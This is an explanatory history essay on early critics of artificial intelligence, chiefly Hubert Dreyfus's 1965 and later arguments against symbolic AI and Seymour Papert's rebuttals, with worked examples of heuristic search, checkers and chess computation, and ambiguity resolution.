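# Early critics of artificial intelligence: Dreyfus, Weizenbaum and the argument from failure to impossibility

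## Early AI and what its critics denied

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the effort to build machines that do things that require intelligence in people, such as proving a theorem, translating a letter or playing chess. It became a research field under that name in the mid-1950s, and within ten years it had critics in print. The best known are the philosophers Hubert Dreyfus and John Searle and the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum, whose main attacks appeared between 1965 and 1980. Their positions differed greatly, though later readers often treat all three as arguing that AI is impossible. The differences are hard to see without knowing what researchers of the time had built and promised.

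### Computers and programs around 1960

A digital computer stores information as strings of bits, each a 0 or a 1, and changes them by carrying out simple instructions in sequence. An instruction might add two numbers or copy a number from one place to another. The most important instruction is the conditional jump, which might send the machine to instruction 500 if a certain number is zero and otherwise let it continue to the next one. A program is a list of such instructions, stored in the machine's memory alongside the data. Burck (1964), in *Will the Computer Outwit Man?*, told readers of the business magazine *Fortune* that ordinary programs ran to thousands of instructions and that somebody had to spell out the rules in minute detail.

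The machines were tiny by later standards. *Elements of a Theory of Human Problem Solving* (Newell, Shaw and Simon, 1958) reports experiments run on JOHNNIAC, a computer at the RAND Corporation, a research institute in California. Its fast memory held 4,096 words of 40 bits each, about 20 kilobytes, or roughly ten typed pages. A slower magnetic drum held a little more than twice that. The machine performed about 15,000 operations per second.

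Bits can also stand for things other than quantities. A programmer can let one string of bits stand for a knight on a chessboard and another for the word "implies", then write instructions that move knights or draw conclusions. This is why it seemed plausible that a calculating machine could be intelligent.

McCarthy, Minsky and colleagues (1955), in *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence*, turned that thought into a plan for a two-month, ten-man study at Dartmouth College in the summer of 1956. They based the study on the conjecture that every feature of intelligence, including learning, can in principle "be so precisely described that a machine can be made to simulate ...". The conjecture depends mainly on whether such descriptions exist, since turning a precise enough description of a task into a program is ordinary work. Much of the later dispute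 was about whether everything people do intelligently can be described this way.

McCarthy and colleagues thought the main obstacle was "our inability to write programs taking full advantage of what we have", not the size or speed of computers. They put no date on the conjecture. Their only short-term forecast was that a well-chosen group could make a significant advance on at least one of the problems in a summer.

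### Symbols and rules

The proposal listed several lines of work, including "neuron nets", an early form of neural networks, which are programs whose behaviour comes from many numerical connections adjusted by training on examples. But symbolic AI, in which programmers write explicit symbols and rules for the machine to manipulate, dominated the field from the 1950s to the 1980s.

Its two most prominent advocates were Allen Newell and Herbert Simon of the Carnegie Institute of Technology in Pittsburgh. They gave the fullest statement of its assumptions only later, in *Computer Science as Empirical Inquiry* (Newell and Simon, 1976), which described a "physical symbol system". Such a system contains symbols, which are physical patterns; expressions, which are arrangements of symbols, such as "p implies q"; and processes that create, change, copy and destroy expressions. An expression stands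 for something outside itself if the system can use the expression to act on that thing or respond to it.

Newell and Simon hypothesised that a physical symbol system has "the necessary and sufficient means for general intelligent action". "Sufficient" means that any large enough system of this kind could be organised to act intelligently across the same range as people. "Necessary" is the bolder claim that anything generally intelligent, including a human being, will turn out on analysis to be such a system. They called the hypothesis empirical and allowed that it could be false, so they could not answer critics by saying it was true by definition or logic.

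### How a heuristic search works

A system needs more than symbols to solve a problem. In Newell and Simon's account, a problem consists of a test for solutions and a way of generating candidates, and a system solves it by generating a candidate that passes the test. There are usually far too many candidates to try them all.

Noughts and crosses (tic-tac-toe) is small enough to show the whole process. Two players take turns to mark a square, and the first to fill a line of three wins. Here it is X's turn, and the numbers mark the empty squares:

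```
 X | 2 | O
---+---+---
 4 | O | 6
---+---+---
 7 | 8 | X
```

A program that searches exhaustively tries X in each of the five empty squares, then every reply by O, then every answer by X, until the board is full or a player has won. Five squares allow at most 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 120 orders of play. A computer can easily search them all, but most of the work is wasted.

The program can search less if it follows a rule of thumb, which is to complete a line if possible and otherwise to block a line that the opponent could complete next. X cannot complete a line, but O threatens to finish the diagonal at square 7. Under the rule, X must take 7, so the program never examines the other four moves. X can then complete a line at either 4 or 8, and whichever square O blocks, X wins at the other. The program has found a forced win by examining two short sequences of moves instead of as many as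 120.

A heuristic is a rule of thumb that lets a program skip most of the possibilities, and a search that relies on such rules is a heuristic search. The saving hardly matters in noughts and crosses, but a chess program cannot play without it. If each side has thirty legal moves at each turn, there are 900 lines of play when looking two turns ahead (one for each side), 810,000 at four turns and 729 million at six. This multiplication with every further turn is called the combinatorial explosion. Even if JOHNNIAC had needed only one operation for each line, when it would really have needed far more, looking six turns ahead would have taken it thirteen and a half hours. A heuristic that keeps only the five most promising moves at each turn cuts the 729 million lines to 15,625, which would take about a second on the same assumption.

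A chess program needs one more device, because no search gets anywhere near the end of the game. The program stops after a few turns and scores each position it reaches, for instance by counting the pieces. It then works backwards, assuming that each side will pick the move that is best for itself, a procedure called minimax. According to the Computer History Museum's *The Minimax Algorithm and Alpha-Beta Pruning*, the chess program that Newell, Shaw and Simon developed in 1958 combined step-by-step search procedures with rules of thumb from well-known chess strategy.

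A heuristic is not guaranteed to work. A rule against giving up the queen for a pawn spares a chess program a great deal of pointless search, but it also makes the program miss the rare chance to force checkmate by giving up the queen. A programmer can add an exception, then an exception to the exception. In 1960 it was an open question whether that process would end in something like good judgement.

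The best evidence that the method worked came from logic. Newell, Shaw and Simon's Logic Theorist was a program that looked for proofs by heuristic search. They gave it the axioms of *Principia Mathematica*, Whitehead and Russell's treatise on the foundations of mathematics, and had it try to prove the first 52 theorems of the book's second chapter in order. It proved 38, about half of them in less than a minute each. It proved one theorem in about ten seconds with all the earlier theorems in memory, but failed with only the axioms. Given the axioms and a single useful earlier theorem as a hint, it succeeded in fifteen minutes. Newell and colleagues thought a human student would behave in much the same way.

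They also estimated that the main exhaustive method they had devised as an alternative would need hundreds or even thousands of years to prove theorems that the Logic Theorist proved in minutes. This comparison overstates the advantage of heuristics, because the estimate applied only to one inefficient procedure. Dreyfus (1965), in *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, pointed to a program by the logician Hao Wang that outperformed the Logic Theorist without heuristics, proving all 52 theorems in under five minutes.

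### What Simon predicted in 1957

On 14 November 1957 Simon addressed a banquet of the Operations Research Society of America in Pittsburgh. Simon and Newell (1958), in *Heuristic Problem Solving*, published the text as their joint work, but the forecasts in it usually carry Simon's name alone. He made four, each with a deadline of ten years:

1. A digital computer would be world chess champion, unless the rules kept it out.
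2. A digital computer would discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem.
3. A digital computer would write music that critics accepted as having considerable aesthetic value.
4. Most theories in psychology would be computer programs, or qualitative statements about what such programs are like.

The chess forecast is the easiest to check, since anyone can look up who the champion is. People could disagree somewhat about whether a theorem is "important", and the music forecast depends on what critics will accept. The psychology forecast is more about how psychologists work than about what computers can do, since psychologists could have written all their theories as programs even if computers still played chess badly.

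The Conversable Economist blog post *1957* (2020) quotes Simon's argument at length. He distinguished well-structured problems, which people can state in numbers and solve with a known procedure, from ill-structured ones, such as an executive's search for the right words in a sick-leave policy. He thought that most important decisions were ill-structured and that heuristic programs had begun to tackle them. He cited a program that learned to tell two printed characters apart, a computer in Illinois that composed counterpoint, another that played "a pretty fair game of checkers", and the Logic Theorist. He warned that successful examples were "still very few", but claimed that there were already machines "that think, that learn, and that create", and that "in a visible future" they would handle as wide a range of problems as the human mind.

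The programs he listed dealt with proofs in logic, checkers and counterpoint, which all have explicit rules. None dealt with anything like the sick-leave policy. Dreyfus's main target was the extrapolation from those successes to ill-structured problems.

### Five things a sceptic might mean

Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014), in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, treat a claim of impossibility as a kind of prediction. The law of conservation of energy, for example, predicts that every perpetual-motion machine will fail. Such a prediction is only as clear as its account of what cannot happen, and people have used "AI is impossible" to mean at least five different things.

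- *This method will not work.* Dreyfus held this of symbolic AI, in 1965 and again in his 1972 book *What Computers Can't Do*.
- *No digital computer can do it.* The philosopher J. R. Lucas held this of minds in 1961, and Dreyfus held it in 1965 of open-ended everyday activities such as using language.
- *It is not near.* The logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel held this of high-quality machine translation in 1960.
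- *A machine that did it would still not understand.* Searle (1980), in *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, held this of any machine whose only qualification is that it runs the right program.
- *It should not be done.* Weizenbaum held this of certain human tasks in his 1976 book *Computer Power and Human Reason*.

Only the claim about digital computers is about a limit in principle, one that no amount of time, money, computing power or ingenuity could remove. That limit does not cover all machines. Dreyfus expected that some non-digital kind of machine might manage the everyday activities "in the long run". Searle went further and wrote that "only a machine could think", since he counted the brain as a machine.

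If no digital computer can do a task, then no symbolic program can do it either, but the reverse does not follow, because another kind of program on the same machine might succeed where hand-written rules fail. If a neural network running on an ordinary digital computer translated novels as well as a good human translator, it would refute the claim that no digital computer can translate well, and it would settle whether good translation is near. It would not show that hand-written rules can translate well. It would also not refute Searle's argument, because he starts by assuming that the machine's answers are indistinguishable from a native speaker's. A moral objection to handing a task to a computer becomes, if anything, more pressing once a computer can do it.

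A decade of bad translation programs is fair evidence that good translation is not coming soon, and some evidence against the methods people tried. It is much weaker evidence about what every possible program could do. Paul Armer, an AI optimist whom Dreyfus quotes, relied on this distinction when he wrote that even if some upper bound on machines existed, there was no evidence that the machines of the day were close to it. Dreyfus answered that the difficulties of the time suggested both that a boundary existed and that it was near, two claims that need separate support.

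Some arguments, such as Lucas's, do not fit neatly into the list. Lucas started from a theorem of the logician Kurt Gödel. In any consistent formal system that contains arithmetic, one can construct a sentence that amounts to "this sentence has no proof in the system", and the system cannot prove it. Lucas held that a machine is such a system and could never recognise its own sentence as true, whereas a person can. Armstrong and colleagues note that this apparent limit on computers does not restrict how well an intelligent machine might perform, so it is unclear what observation could count against the argument.

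The most common kind of sceptic did not write a paper on the subject. The British statistician Good (1962) recalled that when Alan Turing published his defence of thinking machines in 1950, most scientists denied that intelligent machinery was feasible. He said they tended to rely on "primitive scientific induction": the computers they knew had never done anything intelligent, so they concluded that computers never would. People who reason this way seldom specify whether they are ruling out a method, a kind of machine or success in the near future.

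## Dreyfus's 1965 argument that digital computers face a limit

Dreyfus was more specific than the sceptics Good had in mind. He said which machines would fail, at which tasks, and why. In *Hubert Dreyfus*, Brey (2001) traces Dreyfus's interest in artificial intelligence to his students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), who told him that computers had made the theories of knowledge he was teaching obsolete. His brother Stuart worked with computers at RAND, and through him RAND hired Dreyfus to assess the work of Newell and Simon. Dreyfus gave a talk there in August 1964. RAND released the written version, *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, in December 1965 over Newell and Simon's objections.

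Dreyfus asked how far a digital computer could be programmed to do the simple things that children and some animals do, such as playing games, reading sentences and recognising patterns. He set aside whether robots could fall in love or be conscious. His answer combined a survey of results with an argument about the kind of information a digital computer can use. The survey could show that research was in trouble, but he needed the argument to show that the trouble was permanent.

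### The record up to 1965

In 1956 a group at Los Alamos wrote a chess program that played poor but legal moves on a reduced six-by-six board. The Bernstein program for the IBM 704 played on the full board a year later, and Newell, Shaw and Simon's program followed in 1958. In October 1960 a ten-year-old novice beat that program in 35 moves. Dreyfus concluded that nine years of work had produced little beyond a larger board, and that no program could yet play even amateur chess. Work on checkers had gone much better, and a program by Arthur Samuel of IBM had beaten a former Connecticut champion.

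The most detailed reply came from Papert, an AI researcher at MIT. In *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus* (1968), he objected that the early chess programs had played so few games that they were almost certainly full of programming errors. A loss caused by a bug is poor evidence about what other programs could do. Papert had also arranged a game between Dreyfus and a newer MIT chess program, and Dreyfus lost.

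On problem solving, Dreyfus contrasted the Logic Theorist, which proved 38 of 52 theorems, with Wang's program, which proved all 52 without heuristics. Wang (1960), in *Toward Mechanical Mathematics*, reported that his program needed about three seconds for a theorem that had taken the Logic Theorist twelve minutes. The program removed the logical connectives ("and", "or", "implies") from a formula one at a time until only trivial cases remained, a method that always ends in a proof or a disproof. Wang granted that people might call the comparison unfair because the approaches were so different. The machines differed too, but both were digital computers, so the result counts against heuristic search in elementary logic and in favour of digital computers' ability in that field.

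Newell and Simon's next program, the General Problem Solver (GPS), compared its current position with its goal and chose operations that reduced the difference. It solved puzzles such as getting missionaries and cannibals across a river. In December 1962 Newell published a list of the difficulties in organising such programs and wrote that most remained at least partly unsolved. Dreyfus found no reports of progress on them since then. He also cited a forecast by Herbert Gelernter, who had built a program that proved geometry theorems, that had already failed. Gelernter wrote in 1960 that hardly any expert would dispute that machines would be proving interesting theorems in number theory three years later.

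Dreyfus called translation the clearest failure. Five American government agencies had spent about $16 million on it in ten years. A mechanical dictionary had been easy to build, but nobody had found a reliable way to choose the right sense of a word from its context, or to identify the grammatical reading of a sentence that people find obvious. Anthony Oettinger, who had built the first mechanical dictionary in 1954, now thought the outlook for fully automatic, high-quality translation was grim. His laboratory at Harvard had dropped its work on Russian to concentrate on English syntax.

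In pattern recognition, programs could transcribe hand-sent Morse code and learn to recognise hand-printed letters of various sizes. For most of these programs, a programmer had to specify which features to look for. A program by Leonard Uhr and Charles Vossler generated and tested its own features, and Dreyfus admitted that this solved part of the problem, though the program recognised only five letters. Machines for reading print were also late. In 1957 one researcher promised a device within two years, in 1959 Bar-Hillel reported estimates of five years, and in 1963 Oettinger expected machines to handle only very uniform material, such as ordinary typescript.

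Papert attributed the delay in print-reading machines to cost. Computers were expensive, and a machine had to read print more cheaply than a human typist could copy it. He wrote that several dozen kinds were on sale by 1968. Dreyfus's survey does little to show whether a product was late because the problem was deep or because the solution cost too much.

### What people do that programs did not

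Dreyfus thought people avoid the difficulties that stopped the programs by using three abilities, rather than by searching faster or knowing better heuristics. He believed no digital program could have these abilities.

He called one of them *fringe consciousness*, an awareness of things in the background that affects what a person notices. His main example was a chess player who thought aloud while choosing a move. The player first noticed that a rook was undefended, which Dreyfus called "zeroing in", and only then worked through particular moves and replies, which he called "counting out". Newell, Shaw and Simon might say that the player had found the rook by rapid unconscious search. Dreyfus asked why, in that case, the player switched to a slow and clumsy conscious method instead of continuing unconsciously until he found the best move.

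Dreyfus's objection is reasonable against a theory about people but weaker against chess programs, because a program does not have to find a rook the way a person does. Papert pointed out that a chess program can examine all the pieces one by one, and has to do so to find the legal moves. Many programs also had one routine that picked out plausible moves and another that looked ahead from them, which is roughly the division of labour Dreyfus described in people.

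The second ability was telling the essential from the accidental. Newell and Simon had compared the steps GPS took on a logic problem with what a person said while solving the same problem, and reported five discrepancies. In one, the person saw that applying a certain rule would undo an earlier step, and went back to correct that step. GPS did nothing comparable, so Newell and Simon proposed giving it a little hindsight. Dreyfus replied that a program could not recheck every past step at every stage, and that the person must therefore have had some grasp of which step mattered.

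Dreyfus's best evidence was Newell, Shaw and Simon's own planning method. They sorted the twelve operations of a system of logic into eight essential ones, such as reducing "P or P" to "P", and four inessential ones, such as turning "P or Q" into "Q or P". The program ignored the inessential differences, solved the simplified problem, and used the solution as a plan for the full one. Dreyfus observed that the programmers had done the sorting, which he considered the part requiring insight, before the program started.

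The third ability was *tolerance of ambiguity*, or settling what something means only as precisely as the situation requires. "Stand near me" may mean a few inches to a child in a crowd and a mile to a fellow scientist at Los Alamos, and neither listener needs an exact distance.

Dreyfus supported this with an example from Bar-Hillel, in which a boy called John looks for his toy box and finds it "in the pen". Readers know at once that the pen is a playpen, because a toy box does not fit inside a writing pen. Bar-Hillel claimed that no existing or imaginable program could work this out. He dismissed giving the computer a universal encyclopedia because, he argued, the number of facts people know is in a certain sense infinite. This was a much stronger claim than that good machine translation was not near. His example depends on common-sense knowledge, the open-ended everyday knowledge that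 people use without stating it.

Dreyfus thought that recognising patterns takes all three abilities together. A person may recognise an unfamiliar painting as a Cézanne because it resembles a typical Cézanne, even if no list of features fits all of Cézanne's paintings. Dreyfus took the idea from the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein, who compared such cases to a family whose members resemble one another in overlapping ways, even though two of them may have no "exactly similar" trait in common.

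Papert asked what "exactly similar" meant. If two brothers' big noses must match exactly, then even two views of the same man have no trait in common, and even the crudest programs do not rely on such traits. If a rough match is enough, a program can measure noses and compare them. Papert also saw no reason why a program could not use typical examples and intermediate cases, as Dreyfus said people do. A program by Thomas Evans already solved analogy puzzles by finding the changes that turned one geometric figure into another. Papert admitted that he could not name a program that recognised family resemblances as people do.

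Dreyfus used the three abilities to argue against what he called the associationist assumption, the belief that all thinking consists of simple, separate steps. He did not claim that the abilities alone proved a limit. If the assumption is true, suitable steps exist and researchers only have to find them. Dreyfus argued that the comparisons between GPS and its human subjects were evidence against the assumption, and that Newell and Simon kept it by treating each mismatch as a detail to fix. Without the assumption, researchers lose their main reason for expecting success, but Dreyfus acknowledged that this does not show they will fail. He even wrote that no limit could be set on how closely clever heuristics might approximate human results.

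### Three traps

Dreyfus therefore looked for the limit in the information a program has to work on. He argued that everyday situations do not come as a set of explicit facts, and that a program which needs such facts will run into an endless list, an endless regress or a circle.

Dreyfus illustrated the endless list of facts that might matter with a bet on a horse race. He allowed that a program given each horse's age, jockey and past performance might do fairly well, perhaps better than the average handicapper (someone who estimates horses' chances). But other facts occasionally decide a race, such as a horse's allergy to goldenrod or a jockey's recent fight with the owner. Nobody can list every such possibility in advance. A program that has to check whether each one matters will never finish its calculations for a single race. If it leaves some out so that it can finish, it will sometimes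 miss the deciding fact, and then an intelligent person may do better.

Dreyfus said that having the program look at a few extra facts chosen at random would work in chess, where the rules determine every possible move. At the racecourse, the program would first need a list of facts to choose from, or at least a list of the kinds of fact that might matter, and nobody can complete either list. He thought human bettors avoid this problem because unusual possibilities stay on the fringe of consciousness until one becomes important.

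Papert replied that human bettors also miss allergies and quarrels. He accused Dreyfus of the "superhuman human fallacy", comparing the machine with a person who never overlooks anything. Suppose that in 100 races the program picks 35 winners and a good human bettor picks 30, four of which the program missed because it had no information about quarrels. Dreyfus would be right that the program sometimes fails where a person succeeds, but the program would still be the better bettor. To establish that computers face a limit below human ability, Dreyfus would have to show that people do better overall, and the horse-race argument gives no reason to think they do.

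Papert also took Dreyfus's phrase "infinity of facts" to mean that a brain has infinitely many states, which he thought nobody had made plausible. A more charitable reading is possible, because Dreyfus also called the list of facts "indefinitely large", and the claim that nobody could finish such a list does not imply that brains are infinite. But a finite brain must have some way of finding the few facts that matter, which raises the question of why a program could not have one too.

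Dreyfus argued in part that even if a machine could store all the facts, it would not have time to search such an enormous list to resolve an ambiguity. Papert replied that nobody reads through a whole telephone directory to find one number. If a million names are in random order, checking them one by one takes 500,000 steps on average. If they are in alphabetical order, a program can find a name in about 20 steps by looking at the middle name, discarding the half that cannot contain the one it wants, and repeating. Another method, hash coding, calculates from the name where the entry should be and usually finds it in one or two steps.

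This refutes the claim that a long list must take a long time to search, but it does not fully answer the horse-race argument. Both methods require the program to have a name to look up, and the bettor would not know to look under "quarrels". A program might instead search its memory for past situations that resemble the present one. Papert conceded that almost nothing was known about how quickly a computer could solve even a simple version of that problem.

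The endless regress comes from planning. A program with an ill-defined problem must first work out which facts and operations are essential and which are not. A programmer could write a second program to do this, but that program would have to make the same distinction and so might need a third. Dreyfus thought only the programmer could stop the regress, by supplying the distinction. People, in his view, stop it because they have needs. Someone may feel vaguely dissatisfied and learn what they needed only when they find something that relieves the feeling.

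Samuel's checkers program suggests another way to avoid the regress. Samuel gave the program the rules, a sense of direction and an incomplete list of features of a position that might matter, but not how much each feature counted or whether it was good or bad. *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers* (Samuel, 1959) reports that after eight or ten hours of play, a program could learn to play better than the person who wrote it. It could correct its weights from the results of play, so it did not need a higher-level program to identify the essential features. Samuel did choose the list, and winning at checkers is a far more definite goal than relieving a vague dissatisfaction. Still, a programmer who has not specified which features are essential does not have to write an endless series of programs to find them.

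The circle arises because the meaning of each word in a sentence depends partly on the others. If a program must settle all of them before it can settle any, it cannot begin. Dreyfus saw the same problem in chess. Whether a piece is in danger may depend on whether there is a forced mate, which may itself depend on which pieces are in danger. A human player avoids the circle by defining "danger" only as precisely as the decision requires.

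Papert answered with two equations:

x + y = 101  
x − y = 99

Neither equation alone determines x or y, so by Dreyfus's reasoning nobody could start solving them. But adding the equations gives 2x = 200, so x is 100 and y is 1. Two quantities can depend on each other and still have a definite solution that a program can find.

A definition can also refer to itself and still work. Programmers define the factorial of n (the product of all the whole numbers from 1 to n) as n times the factorial of n − 1, and set the factorial of 0 at 1. The factorial of 3 is then 3 × 2 × 1 × 1, or 6. The process ends because each step uses a smaller number until it reaches 0. A chess program could define danger in a similar way, looking one exchange further at each step and stopping after a fixed number of exchanges. Its judgement would be rough, but by Dreyfus's own account human judgement is rough too.

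Papert used the name "unthinkable fallacy" for declaring a procedure impossible because one cannot think how to carry it out. He distinguished "Turing barriers", which no finite machine can pass, from "theory barriers", which exist only because nobody yet has the necessary knowledge. Stager and Martinez, in *Why Is A 60-Year-Old AI Argument Suddenly Everywhere?* (2026), argue that Dreyfus repeatedly mistook gaps in knowledge for permanent barriers. The circle argument is a good example of this mistake. But Papert also wrote that resolving ambiguity was a serious practical difficulty in programs for speech, vision and language, and that problems with many interdependent variables raised deep mathematical questions.

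### Four kinds of activity

Dreyfus sorted intelligent activities into four areas according to how far they call on the three human abilities.

| Area | What marks it | Examples | What Dreyfus expected of digital computers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Associationistic | Meaning and context do not matter; people learn by repetition | Memorising nonsense syllables, word-by-word translation, mazes by trial and error | Success |
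| Non-formal | Meaning and context matter and are not explicit; people learn from clear examples | Riddles, translating a natural language, recognising varied and distorted patterns | Failure |
| Simple formal | Rules and meanings are fully explicit, and a program can calculate enough of the possibilities | Noughts and crosses, checkers, elementary logic, reading a typed page | Success, with more progress to come |
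| Complex formal | Rules are explicit, but there are too many possibilities to work through | Chess, go, proofs in areas of mathematics that no general procedure can decide | Limited success |

Dreyfus used his table of intelligent activities to explain why early results had misled people. Researchers assumed that all these activities lay on one scale of difficulty, so that a program for logic was a step towards a program for English. Dreyfus thought the activities fell into separate areas, and that success in one did not imply progress in another. He compared the researchers to a man who climbs a tree and reports progress towards the moon.

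The paper is not quite consistent about complex formal activities such as chess. Dreyfus wrote in the summary that only two of the four types of activity could be programmed, and that significant developments in the other two would have to wait for an entirely different sort of computer. In the main text, he allowed that digital computers could handle complex formal activities to a small extent. He also recommended that people and machines share the work. A chess player could find the interesting part of the board and leave a machine to count out the moves, and a translator could use a mechanical dictionary.

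The distinction between checkers and chess is the easiest part of the table to test, because both games have explicit rules and countable possibilities. Dreyfus wrote that in checkers "one can explore all possibilities to a depth of as many as twenty moves". He reasoned that a program could therefore play well without heuristics that prune the search, so he put checkers in the simple formal area.

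Papert calculated how long a computer would take to examine every sequence of twenty moves in checkers before choosing a single move. A player has about seven legal moves on average. Even with only five, there are about 95 trillion sequences, which would take three years to examine at one microsecond each. With seven, it would take about 2,500 years. Dreyfus may have meant that a program could follow some lines of play that far, but that is also true of chess.

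The number twenty seems to come from a memory limit that Samuel described. His program normally looked three moves ahead and went further when there was a capture or an exchange to resolve, but it stopped at twenty because the memory for storing moves ran out. Checkers also turned out to need pruning. *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers. II* reported a much improved program that made full use of "alpha-beta" pruning, which discards moves that cannot change the final choice. The program also used several kinds of forward pruning, which restricted the moves it examined, and so it could look much further ahead.

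The remaining difference is one of degree. With seven possible moves a turn, there are 117,649 lines of play over six turns, compared with 729 million in chess. The gap is large, and Dreyfus had a point that a difference in degree between formal systems can become a difference in kind in practice. But faster machines and better pruning can narrow such a gap. Papert added that nobody had proved that perfect chess required an exhaustive search. Whether a shorter method existed was an open mathematical question that general observations about human thought could not settle.

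### From discrete hardware to explicit facts

All three traps depend on the same inference. Dreyfus reasoned that because a digital computer is a discrete machine, its programs could handle only explicit and unambiguous information. He cited Newell, who had described GPS as accepting tasks defined in terms of discrete objects. He also cited Edward Feigenbaum and Julian Feldman, who edited a well-known anthology on AI and had written that a computer user's statements must be "unambiguous and complete". But Newell was describing one program, and Feigenbaum and Feldman were describing how people must write instructions, so neither remark settles what the symbols inside a program can represent.

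Papert said that Dreyfus was punning on the word "determinate". The symbol x is determinate as a symbol even when the number it stands for is unknown, and programs routinely handled such symbols. An assembler, which translates a programmer's instructions into machine code, often reads the text twice. If the first reading turns up a reference to a part of the program it has not reached, it leaves the location open and fills it in on the second. It therefore uses an incomplete picture of the whole to settle the parts. Dreyfus had said in a later article that it was hard to imagine a computer doing this.

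A program can treat ambiguity in the same way. Suppose, using invented numbers for Bar-Hillel's example, that a program starts by giving "pen" a 90 per cent probability of meaning a writing pen and a 10 per cent probability of meaning a playpen. It also estimates that people describe a toy box as being inside the pen once in 10,000 mentions of a writing pen and once in 100 mentions of a playpen. Multiplying gives 0.9 × 0.0001 = 0.00009 for the writing pen and 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001 for the playpen, so the playpen is now about 92 per cent likely. Every number in the calculation is a definite string of bits, yet the program has never had to treat the word as unambiguous. It can stop there if 92 per cent is good enough for the purpose.

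The hard part is getting the estimates. Somebody must tell the program that toy boxes are bigger than writing pens, along with a vast number of similar facts, or find a way for it to learn them. Bar-Hillel and Dreyfus were right that this was a formidable problem, and nobody in 1965 had solved it. But it is a problem of acquiring and using knowledge, and it does not follow from computers storing bits.

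Dreyfus also drew an example from vision. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, two lines of equal length look unequal because of the short strokes at their ends. He wrote that a machine scanning the figure point by point would "simply perceive the lines as equal". According to Papert, some programs misjudged the lines in the same direction as people do. A program has to examine the space around a line to identify it, and what it finds there can affect the result. Papert also mentioned a program by Adolfo Guzman that divided a drawing into solid objects by combining local clues that were each ambiguous on their own, such as places where one edge meets another in a T.

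But Dreyfus himself made the concession that most weakens the inference from discrete hardware to a limit on what computers can do. He accepted that the brain obeys the laws of physics and chemistry, and that a digital computer with enough memory and time could solve the equations for any physical process. In principle, then, it could simulate a brain. The simulation would respond to ambiguous sentences and undefended rooks as the brain does while still running on discrete hardware, so the discreteness of the hardware cannot rule out such behaviour.

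One of his two answers was that simulating a physical process is different from carrying out the same information processing. He imagined a solution of ions that settles into equilibrium in moments, while a digital computer might need centuries to solve the equations describing it. Nobody would conclude from such a simulation that the ions settle by solving equations. This is a good reply to anyone who infers that people must think in computer-like steps because a computer could simulate them. It does not limit what computers can do, and Dreyfus said that it did not refute the weaker claim that they could reproduce intelligent behaviour in their own way.

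Dreyfus also answered that simulating the brain was impractical, because nobody knew its equations and calculating even the simplest reaction would take prohibitively long. That was true in 1965, but more knowledge and computing power could change it, so it does not establish a limit in principle. Dreyfus nevertheless wrote that the attempt to handle ill-structured everyday problems on digital computers "seems to reach its absolute limit". Given his concession, his argument supports only the narrower claim that programs working from explicit facts and rules would fail at everyday tasks, and that simulating the brain in full physical detail was hopeless in practice.

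Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, had suggested that translation and pattern recognition might need a new type of computer, whose individual parts did not perform simple, easily described functions. Dreyfus took this to mean a machine that was not digital, and placed his long-term hopes in such a machine. But a digital computer can also simulate parts of that kind without simulating the chemistry of a brain. In 1959, Samuel had described networks of switches that learn from reward and punishment and noted that a digital computer could simulate them, though he thought practical versions were a long way off. In a later essay, Dreyfus and his brother distinguished a school that used computers to manipulate symbols and relied on logic from one that used them to simulate interacting neurons and relied on statistics.

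## Dreyfus's later case from common sense, skill and the body

Dreyfus kept his conclusion and rebuilt the argument for it several times. Dreyfus (1972), in *What Computers Can't Do*, turned from the limits of hardware to the beliefs that made researchers confident. In the 1979 edition he described common sense as a kind of know-how. *Mind over Machine* (1986), which he wrote with his brother Stuart, added a theory of how people acquire skill. Dreyfus (1992), in *What Computers Still Can't Do*, called this work "a repeatedly revised attempt to justify my intuition" that symbolic AI would fail. He had formed that intuition by reading Martin Heidegger, Maurice Merleau-Ponty and the later Wittgenstein, philosophers who stressed practical, everyday understanding.

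Dreyfus narrowed his target over time. His 1965 paper was about digital computers in general, and its three traps depended on what such machines could take in. By 1992 he was mainly criticizing programs that work from explicit facts and rules, and he conceded that nobody had proved even those incapable of general intelligence.

### Four assumptions behind the optimism

Dreyfus thought the results of the 1960s could not explain why researchers were still so hopeful. He attributed their confidence to four assumptions, which he said they treated as axioms although each was an unconfirmed hypothesis.

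The *biological assumption* is that the brain processes information in discrete steps, with some equivalent of on/off switches. The standard example was the neuron, which either fires an electrical pulse or doesn't. Dreyfus replied that the brain is digital only if each pulse stands for a step in the processing. If the number of pulses per second is what matters, the brain works with a continuous quantity, as an analogue device does. He cited John von Neumann, a pioneer of the digital computer, who had suggested in 1956 that nerves carry meaning partly in this way. If the assumption is false, researchers cannot point to the brain as a working digital program, but some other digital program might still be intelligent.

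The *psychological assumption* is that the mind applies formal rules to bits of information. Feigenbaum, for example, held that people who tie their shoelaces unconsciously follow the rule they once learned. Dreyfus compared this to saying that anyone who learned to cycle with training wheels must now be using invisible ones. He also thought the assumption seemed more plausible because "information" has two senses. In ordinary speech information has meaning, but in Shannon's mathematical theory it is only a measure of how many alternatives a message rules out. If the assumption is false, programs like GPS do not explain how people think, though a machine could still match people's behaviour by a different method.

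Researchers who took that position relied on the *epistemological assumption* that formal rules can describe all orderly behaviour and that a computer can use those rules to reproduce it, whether or not people follow them. Dreyfus's example was a cyclist, who stays upright by steering along a series of curves whose sharpness is inversely proportional to the square of the speed. No cyclist works this out, but the rule describes what a successful cyclist does.

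Dreyfus accepted rules of this sort for physical motion, and the linguist Noam Chomsky's rules for which sentences are grammatical. But he denied that there could be similar rules for using sentences in real situations. People discussing promising authors will understand "The idea is in the pen", although it fits no rule about which objects fit inside pens. A programmer can add a rule for this case, but speakers can break that rule too and still be understood. Rules also need further rules about when to apply them. Brey gives the example of the word "hot", which often, but not always, means "peppery" in a text about Mexican food. The rule for choosing a meaning therefore needs exceptions, and those exceptions need exceptions. If the epistemological assumption is false, hand-written rules will never reproduce everyday behaviour. A neural network might, because nobody has to write rules for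 the behaviour itself.

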